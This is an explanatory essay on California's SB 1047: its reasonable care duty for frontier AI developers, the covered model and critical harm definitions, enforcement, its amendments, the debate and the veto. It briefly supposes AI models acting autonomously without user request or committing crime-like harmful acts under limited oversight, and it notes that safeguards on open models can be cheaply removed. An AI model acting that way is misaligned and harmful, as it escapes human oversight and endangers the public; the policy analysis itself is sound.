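# California's SB 1047: the "reasonable care" duty for frontier AI developers, its veto and the law that followed

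## What did SB 1047 require AI developers to do?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to keep those models from causing or enabling disasters, such as a biological attack or a highly damaging cyberattack on a power grid. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. According to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, its sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August 2024, and the Senate did so the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so it never took effect. A year later he signed a narrower transparency law,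 SB 53.

### Negligence and the general duty of care

"Reasonable care" is a term from negligence, the branch of tort law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take such care. Tort law covers civil wrongs, for which the injured person can sue for compensation but the wrongdoer does not go to prison. Someone who sues for negligence has to establish a duty to be careful, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. In *Rowland v. Christian*, the leading California case, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968, a guest cut his hand on a cracked bathroom faucet handle that his host knew about but had not mentioned. The host owed her guest ordinary care, a jury could find that she breached that duty by not warning him, the handle caused the cut, and the injured hand was the damage.

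The duty in that case came from California's Civil Code section 1714, a short and very broad statute that makes everyone responsible for an injury that results from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The rule applies to companies as well as individuals, and a plaintiff does not need a special law about faucets or software.

California judges read juries a standard definition of negligence, which the law firm Nakase Wade reprints as *401. Basic Standard of Care*. Under this definition, a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. Courts have rarely set a more precise standard, because ordinary care in one setting may be negligence in another. The companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence*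 (2024), also requires the defendant's negligence to have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury decides whether the defendant fell short of it on the facts of the case.

Some limits on the general duty bear on AI. A defendant usually has no duty to protect people from a third party's misconduct unless a special relationship exists, but that rule does not apply if the defendant put the victim in danger. After a large gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed no duty to guard against purely economic losses, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. Courts can also exempt whole categories of conduct from the duty for policy reasons. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote for a majority that a drug company owed no duty of care to users of an existing, non-defective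 HIV drug when it decided whether to bring a possibly safer one to market. The majority found that the harm was too hard to foresee from early trials and that a duty would burden drug research too heavily. Groban also noted that statutes and regulations may define what reasonable care means in a particular setting.

SB 1047 would have been roughly that kind of statute. It kept the open-ended standard and added specific obligations for a small group of companies. Those developers would have had duties from before the first day of training, and a state official could have gone to court over them. An ordinary negligence claim, by contrast, needs an injured plaintiff, so the law influences conduct beforehand only through the prospect of paying damages later. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a later bill on AI liability, described that prospect as a direct financial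 incentive to invest in testing and monitoring.

### Which models, which harms

The bill applied to "covered models", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that went to the governor, defined in two ways. First, a model was covered if its training both took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Second, fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From January 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency could revise the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which changed only with inflation. Newsom later objected to using size as the measure.

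The duties fell on the "developer", the person or company that did the initial training or a large enough fine-tune. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting someone else's covered model had no duties under the safety provisions. The original developer had to consider what others might do with its model, because most of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives": unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some altered copies. Oddly, the list, read literally, includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out a cheap fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards. The bill's supporters evidently did not intend this gap, since their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. Other clauses partly closed the gap by requiring developers to test for the effects of later modification.

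"Critical harm" meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
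- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The Legislature did not define "mass casualties", and it deliberately left the last item open-ended. A court would have had to decide how many deaths qualified and which other harms were comparable.

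Exclusions narrowed the definition considerably. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. A model that repeats a recipe from an easily found web page adds nothing to the danger. The senator's office added the words "ordinary person" late. Nathan Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that if a model combines obscure virology papers as an expert would, and someone uses the result to build a weapon, the harm should still count even though every paper was public.

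Harm also fell outside the definition if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable it. Calvin's example is a bad actor who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The supporters' summary predicted that judges would often apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the attacker would have managed the same thing without the developer's activities. That reading is plausible, but the bill did not define "materially", and a summary by its supporters would not have bound a court. Similarly, if a covered model was one component of a larger system and did not materially contribute to that system's ability to do harm, its developer was not responsible for the result.

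### The duty, clause by clause

Before training a covered model, a developer had to put in place a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing, safeguards and shutdown. The developer also had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Section 22603(a)(3) required the plan to specify protections and procedures that would meet that duty if successfully implemented.

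The developer had to act as a careful developer would to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It did not have to guarantee that the model was safe or remove every risk. Earlier drafts had used "reasonable assurance" instead of "reasonable care". The bill defined neither "reasonable care" nor "unreasonable risk". The supporters' summary treats both as standard legal terms, meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation and a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. The second definition is close to circular, as is much of negligence law, which leaves juries to decide what is reasonable.

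The clause also required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail that an outsider could readily check whether the developer had followed them. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure for unreasonable risk and explain how the tests accounted for changes people might make to the model after training, including removing its safeguards. Within those limits, developers could choose their own methods, and no official had to approve the protocol. The developer had to publish it with redactions and send a copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

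Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that its own protocol "is implemented as written", with senior staff responsible for compliance. The clause doesn't mention reasonable care, so a developer that departed from its protocol for a sensible reason, without first amending it, would still have violated the clause. This gave developers an incentive to promise less, though the requirement that the protocol itself satisfy the duty of care discouraged this.

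Section 22603(a)(8) also required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. If a danger came to light that a developer's protocol did not address, having followed the protocol was therefore not a sufficient defence.

Developers had further duties before releasing a model or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. These duties would have covered a company that kept a model private but used it to write its own software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Section 22603(b)(3) required it to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against such harm. Section 22603(b)(4) required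 it to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted from them, back to the model. Tracing would not prevent an attack, but without it investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used.

Section 22603(c) forbade a developer to release a covered model or derivative, or to use it outside training and evaluation, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. This clause does not mention "reasonable care" and, unlike the others, concerns the model rather than the developer's behavior. A developer might therefore run every sensible test, find nothing alarming, release the model in good faith and still breach the ban if the tests had missed an unreasonable risk.

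The drafters left open whether a court should judge the risk by what a careful developer knew or could have known on the day of release, or by everything known at the time of trial. On the first reading, the ban in (c) and the duty of care would nearly always have given the same answer. On the second, (c) would have been much closer to strict liability, where a defendant is liable however careful it was. California courts are wary of hindsight when they decide whether a duty exists, and Groban's opinion repeats a warning that everything looks foreseeable afterwards. A judge might well have applied the same caution to SB 1047, though the bill's wording did not require it.

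### The four factors, and an invented case

For the clauses that did turn on reasonable care, the California Legislature gave courts some help. Section 22606(b) listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
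- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could do well on each and still lose, or do badly on one and still win. The comparison with other developers resembles how negligence law already treats industry custom. A jury may consider what others in the industry do, but it can still find that the whole industry was careless.

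A hypothetical case shows how the factors might have worked. A company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. Its safety protocol is good and requires, among other things, a two-week test before release in which biologists measure how much the model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Because the company is behind schedule and a rival is about to launch, the executives skip the test and release the model. Five months later, a small group uses the model's step-by-step help to produce a pathogen that kills several hundred people.

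The quality of the protocol helps the company, but it also shows that the company understood the danger, which makes it harder to argue that a careful developer would not have thought of it. The company has almost no defence on whether it implemented the protocol faithfully. In the comparison with other developers, it looks much worse if every rival runs a similar test before release. If several rivals also skip theirs under pressure, it can argue that it was no worse than they were, which would help its case but not decide it. As for the rigor of its risk work, the company may have tested thoroughly for cyberattacks and autonomous misbehaviour, but it did not test for the risk that caused the harm. A court could still find for the company if, for example, it had run a nearly equivalent test earlier on a version of the model that hardly differed. On the bare facts, though, a court seems likely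 to find that the company failed to take reasonable care.

The state could have proved a violation without that finding. The company breached section 22603(a)(4) by not implementing its protocol as written, whether or not skipping the test was careless. The link to the deaths would have been harder to prove. If the group could have got the same help from an ordinary web search, the event would not have counted as a critical harm. If the skipped test would have found no problem, skipping it made no difference, and the Attorney General would have had to rely on another failing or on the ban in (c), with its uncertainty about hindsight.

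### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General could sue over the safety duties, though employees could ask a court for protection if a developer silenced or punished them for reporting problems. The main penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. For the invented company, with its $200 million of compute, that would be up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

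These penalties applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, or harm to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin explained that the senator added this limit in August 2024 to address worries about premature enforcement. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so injury to one person was enough. A developer that published its protocol late faced no such penalty if the delay caused no harm or imminent danger.

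The Attorney General could also seek monetary damages, punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. The condition about harm or imminent risk applied to the penalties but not to injunctions, which left room for the state to take legal action before anything had gone wrong. For instance, a court might have ordered a developer to run the tests in its protocol before releasing a model. Calvin pointed out that California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called high but reachable.

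Several other provisions would have helped the state learn of trouble in time. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

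Section 22606(c) voided any contract term that sought to waive a developer's liability under the bill or shift it to customers in exchange for access to the model. It also required courts to disregard a corporate structure that affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

The act gave private citizens no new right to sue over the safety duties, but section 22608 did not limit their existing rights. In the invented case, the families of the dead could have brought ordinary negligence claims under section 1714 while the Attorney General pursued the company under the act. They would have faced the usual difficulties, chiefly the company's argument that it was not responsible for the killers because they were third parties. But they could also have used the company's published protocol as evidence, since it included a test the company never ran.

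## Why did "reasonable care" replace "reasonable assurance"?

Legislators added the duty of reasonable care to SB 1047 in August 2024, about two weeks before the final votes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between the bill Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February and the text that went to the governor. Earlier versions required developers to show some level of justified confidence in the safety of their models. Legislators reworded that requirement several times before replacing it with a standard for the developer's conduct.

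### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable assurance"

*SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the "positive safety determination" that the 20 March version of the bill relied on. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable harms much like those the final bill called critical harms. It counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

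A developer that could rule all this out certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not rule it out could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it needed a safety and security protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. Developers therefore had to meet the early bill's strictest standard only to get the exemption, and could release a model without meeting it. The bill also excused honest mistakes if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

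In its text of 16 April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The test was still whether the developer could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. But the same text already required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" either that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms.

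By 5 June "reasonable assurance" had replaced the earlier phrase, and a developer could claim the exemption if it could give reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability. The Legislature had also added a definition, which appears in the bill text at the end of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. It said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This ruled out the two strictest readings but did not specify how far below practical certainty a developer could fall.

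The same committee abolished the exemption. Developers had to claim it before training a model, and the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model without training it and could not train it without first deciding whether it was safe. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could still train under the bill's other duties. The committee's second reason was that the bill assumed every model above the computing threshold carried some inherent risk, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

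Under the committee's version, every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol that, if followed, gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to identify specific tests and the results needed to give that assurance. The new focus on risk helped developers a little, because a model with a dangerous ability might still be acceptably safe behind strong safeguards, but developers could no longer opt out.

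Derivatives made the standard especially hard to meet. The original developer remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), whereas OpenAI's own guidance implied that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the thresholds from 2027. Until then, developers would have had to give assurance about modifications they could not see or control.

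### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as written but offered to if the Legislature made a long list of changes. Anthropic agreed that developers should have safety protocols that the public can see, and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own.

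Anthropic objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". The state could sue a developer for large penalties because its protocol or tests fell short of reasonable assurance, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but AI safety still depended on original research. It said its own leaders had spent months drafting a Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary equivalent of a protocol, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily prescribe the wrong precautions.

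Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care", and a company would be more likely to be liable if its defective protocol had contributed to the catastrophe. Anthropic expected the published protocols to become a record of what companies considered a reasonable standard of care.

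This is a sensible way to regulate when nobody knows the right precautions, but it relies heavily on the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay for $400 billion of damage, so it has no more to lose from a disaster of that size than from a $5 billion one. Relative to the damage, the incentive to take care is weakest for the largest catastrophes, which were the bill's main concern.

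### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, and the amended text appeared on 19 August. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin, writing for one of the sponsors, gave two reasons for the change. The first was that models can behave in unexpected ways, so a developer cannot foresee every harm, and the new wording made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. The second was that reasonable care was already the most common standard in tort law.

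Several other amendments changed what the duty meant in practice:

- Civil penalties now required a violation that caused actual harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.
- Developers no longer certified their compliance under penalty of perjury. They submitted statements of compliance to the Attorney General, under the existing law on false documents.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The Government Operations Agency took over three of its tasks: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors.
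- Developers had to record their specific tests before releasing a model, and no longer had to specify them before training, when they might not yet know which tests they would need.

The perjury clause had made the old standard look more frightening than it was. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to predict how people would misuse their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that a perjury conviction in California requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest but mistaken safety assessment would not have been perjury. Brookings expected removing the clause to make little practical difference.

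Losing the Frontier Model Division probably mattered more. In the June version, the division would have issued guidance on what the duties required, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and drafted model jury instructions. The Government Operations Agency took over the guidance, but the jury instructions were not among the three tasks Calvin listed. Courts would have had to work out what reasonable care meant with less help from a specialist body, using the four factors introduced by the same amendments.

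Anthropic got much of what it had asked for, though less on the central question of who decides what counts as adequate safety.

| Anthropic's proposal in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Companies decide the content of their protocols | Companies choose their methods, but the protocol must satisfy the duty of reasonable care |
| Protocol quality counts towards reasonable care after a catastrophe | Protocol quality is one of four factors, whether or not a catastrophe has occurred |
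| Narrow limits on enforcement before harm | Penalties need harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the board that was to supervise it grows from five members to nine |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, alongside the threshold for operations |
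| Remove the duty of computing providers to check their customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Delete the open-ended category of critical harm | Kept |

Anthropic proposed using reasonable care mainly as a test for liability after a catastrophe. Wiener instead made it a continuing duty that began before training. A developer with a weak protocol would have been in breach from the start, even if the state could not yet fine it. The mandatory audits would have followed binding state rules and started two years earlier than in the June version.

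### How the two standards differ

Both standards concerned an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a court would have examined different things under each. Under reasonable assurance, it would have considered how much confidence the protocol and its tests justified. If they left too much doubt about the model's safety, the developer would have failed to meet the standard, however hard it had tried. Under reasonable care, the court would have considered what the developer knew, what it tested, which safeguards it used, and whether a reasonable developer in its position would have done more. Remaining doubt about the model would still have been relevant, but only as one of the circumstances a careful developer has to respond to.

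The testing requirements show the difference. The June version required the protocol to identify tests and results sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The final text required it to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could meet the final requirement with a thorough investigation even if the results were inconclusive.

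Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice build a biological weapon. It writes every test specialists recommend into its protocol, pays outside biologists to look for anything the tests miss, and adds filters and monitoring. The model passes, but the specialists agree that even the best existing tests miss a dangerous ability one time in five. Under the June version, the developer could well fail to meet the standard, because tests that weak may not justify enough confidence, and the lack of better tests would not excuse it. Under the final version, it has a strong defence because it did everything a reasonable developer would have done.

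The defence might still not succeed. A jury could decide that a careful developer, knowing how weak its tests were, would have withheld the model until better tests existed. Both versions also separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The two standards therefore differ most in what they require of the design of protocols and tests, and less in what they require at release.

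Brookings judged that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more, but that reasonable care was far better established, with hundreds of years of precedent behind it. The likely result of the change was less rigour in safety and more certainty about the law. The loss of rigour seems real, as the biological weapons case suggests, but the gain in certainty was limited. Judges and juries know how to apply reasonable care, but no precedent established how much testing a reasonable developer of a frontier model performs, so developers could not have known in advance what a court would require.

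Brookings also suspected that the old standard was removed partly because of a misunderstanding. Opponents often said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, and a group of Caltech researchers called the required confidence "virtually impossible". The bill already contained the line about full and practical certainty when the researchers wrote this. But the opponents had a point about derivatives, since the committee itself had doubted that a developer could do what the bill required for them. Calvin doesn't mention a misunderstanding in his explanation, though his remark that developers cannot foresee every harm responds to the same complaint.

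### Could the state still act before harm?

Many accounts of the August amendments say the state lost its power to act before something went wrong. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. An article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, went further, saying the state could seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event.

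The final text does not support either claim, because the condition about harm or imminent risk applied only to civil penalties. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a careless release before anyone was hurt. The blogger thezvi correctly wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that an injunction was the only remedy if a developer failed to take reasonable care and no harm followed.

The August text was broader than the June version in one respect. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June bill allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but put no such limit on civil penalties. The final bill reversed this, lifting the limit on injunctions but removing the state's power to fine a developer for careless work that had not yet hurt or endangered anyone. That loss mattered because a possible fine gives a company a reason to be careful even when it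 doubts that a disaster will ever happen, and a court order to do the work properly costs it much less.

### Passage

The Legislature amended the bill again on 22 August. In the final votes a week later, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. The official record gives these figures, and the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* match them. Other published counts of the Assembly vote differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives 41–9, CalMatters (2024) gives 48–15, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49–15. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add or change their votes after the roll call.

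In May, the Senate passed an earlier and in some ways stricter version by 32 to 1. Despite the August concessions, opposition in the Senate grew to nine votes. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

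## Was the duty a fair restatement of existing law or an unworkable burden?

By the time the bill reached Newsom, its supporters were presenting reasonable care as little more than what the law already required of developers, and its opponents were calling it a burden no developer could meet. Some of the best-known criticism was of earlier wording, which required reasonable assurance. The Caltech researchers who called the required confidence "virtually impossible" were writing about that standard, as was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) in its 2 August letter to Wiener. Only some of their objections still apply to the final duty.

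### Did developers already owe the duty?

The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill only made the law clearer. Brookings agreed that the bill largely spelled out what an existing standard meant for frontier models. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that a company owes the existing duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A developer could therefore owe damages to people who had never used its model.

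Courts have begun to hear such claims. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a plaintiff alleges that her son's harmful dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. The court let her negligence claim proceed. This only partly helps the supporters' argument, because the son was using the company's own product. It is harder to decide whether a developer is liable when a criminal uses its model to injure strangers.

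Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was narrow because contracts govern most uses of software, and courts defer to the contract when a customer sues in negligence over a purely financial loss. That is right about customers, but a bystander killed in an attack on a power grid has no contract with the developer. The firm's point is stronger for financial losses. The bill counted $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm. If much of that damage was lost income rather than broken equipment, the victims might have recovered nothing under ordinary negligence law, as in the California gas leak case.

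The bill also went beyond negligence law. It would have let the Attorney General sue on the public's behalf, sometimes before anyone was hurt, and required companies to publish safety plans and have them audited. The penalties would have gone to a state law enforcement fund rather than to victims.

Each addition was a reason to want the bill, since a bill that changed nothing would have made nobody safer, but also a reason to doubt that it merely restated the law. It is more accurate to say that the test of whether a developer had been careful came from existing law, while most of the provisions around that test were new. Anthropic came close to this view in July, when it described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying" tort law.

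The records the bill required might have helped careful companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from case studies in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. But those records would help a plaintiff if a company had ignored its own safety plan.

Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill unnecessary because federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. This is compatible with its complaint about sweeping new liability only because those criminal laws apply to the attacker and not to the developer. The argument therefore depends on the view that the attacker alone should answer for the harm.

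### Misuse by third parties

Many opponents thought the duty was an unworkable burden. On 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse alongside the person responsible, even though no developer can predict every use of a model. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that her account did not match his understanding of the bill. After the bill was amended, the technology trade group NetChoice and seven other organisations wrote in the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that it still regulated the development of models when it should have targeted their misuse.

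*Vote “No” on SB 1047*, a flyer from the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition that also postdates the August amendments, compared models to engines. It likened the bill to a law that would make the designers of powerful engines guarantee that nobody could ever use one to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The law would also hold them automatically liable for any harm, even if the engine had no defect and they had no part in building the car.

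The words "guarantee" and "automatically" misdescribe the duty of reasonable care, which did not require developers to ensure perfect safety or to pay for harm regardless of fault. The separate release ban might have come closer to fitting that description. Even without those two words, the comparison raises a fair question about why the maker of a general-purpose component should be responsible for what other people do with it.

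Anthropic had argued in its July letter that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures against them. It said courts would rightly not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, but that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse destructive requests.

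This argument is strongest for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the company can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It is weaker when outsiders can retrain the model. Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. After release, the developer of such a model is in much the same position as the engine designer, although the developer chose to release the model.

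Negligence law has long covered carelessness that leads to harm through someone else's crime. If a man lends his car to an obviously drunk friend, the friend's offence does not excuse him, because a crash is the danger that made the loan careless. Similarly, a hacker's crime does not by itself excuse a company that holds sensitive data, and Fathom lists missing firewalls and ignored vulnerabilities among the usual grounds for suing such companies. A later crime tends to relieve the first party of responsibility only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen that use.

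Even when harm is foreseeable, a court can decline to recognise a duty of care for policy reasons, as California's Supreme Court later did for drug research in *Gilead*. In lawsuits brought by the state, SB 1047 would have removed any doubt that developers owed such a duty. This may have been the bill's largest change to the substance of the law, as opposed to its enforcement.

The words "materially enabled" limited the duty. The Chamber's coalition worried about a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. If an older, freely available model would have served the attackers just as well, the developer's model did not materially enable the attack. If only the newer model could turn the data into workable instructions, it probably did. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, for instance by trying similar fine-tuning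 before release and finding that it added little. Cases in between would have been difficult, because a court might not have considered it material help if a model shortened a weapons project from three years to two.

### Could release be reasonable if a catastrophe was possible?

The Chamber's coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm. Negligence law has a well-known way to think about this, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

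B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P becomes the size of the reduction. California's standard jury instruction does not contain the formula, but it is a useful test of the coalition's question.

Suppose a developer fears a catastrophe that would cause $100 billion of damage. It could halve the chance of that catastrophe by spending $40 million on another month of testing and better safeguards.

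| Chance of catastrophe without the extra work | Expected harm the work prevents | Does care require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | No |

The answer changes at a chance of 1 in 1,250, where the work prevents exactly $40 million of expected harm.

Since the work halves the danger, the expected harm that remains equals the amount prevented, or $500 million in the worst row. If releasing the model would bring the public $2 billion of benefits, release passes Hand's test in every row. So, to answer the coalition, release can be reasonable without certainty. A jury might still object to release in the first row, where a 1 in 200 chance of disaster remains after the precaution.

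The difficulty is in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody had comparable records for AI catastrophes. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the values they would assign to the same precaution differ by a factor of a thousand.

Much of the dispute over the duty was about this probability. NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "entirely theoretical", since no third party had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had taken the opposite view on 7 August in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are Turing Award-winning computer scientists, Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist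 at Berkeley. They considered the risks probable and serious enough to justify safety testing, and thought some catastrophes might become possible within years. The absence of past attacks was weak evidence against these risks, because the bill was mainly about models that did not exist yet. But the professors gave no probability that a court could have used in Hand's formula.

A court could still have examined how a developer reached its own risk estimate. A company could have defended a low estimate if it had tested hard for dangerous abilities and found little, but not if it had never looked. The final bill made the rigor of a developer's investigation one of four factors in judging reasonable care, which made sense because nobody can measure the risk well.

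### Judging care when industry practice is young

Frontier developers had few settled practices against which a court could judge any one of them. Anthropic said in July 2024 that its safety policy was the industry's first and was less than a year old. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the standard of care is also hard to state for software in general, which is partly why lawyers have struggled to bring negligence theories against software developers.

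Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter on 7 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to apply the bill were underdeveloped, and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the concern about immature science on 19 August, after the amendments. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had released some in July. The final text did require developers to "consider" the guidance. The Chamber's coalition, which also opposed the bill, cited the July draft guidance as evidence that the federal government was already acting.

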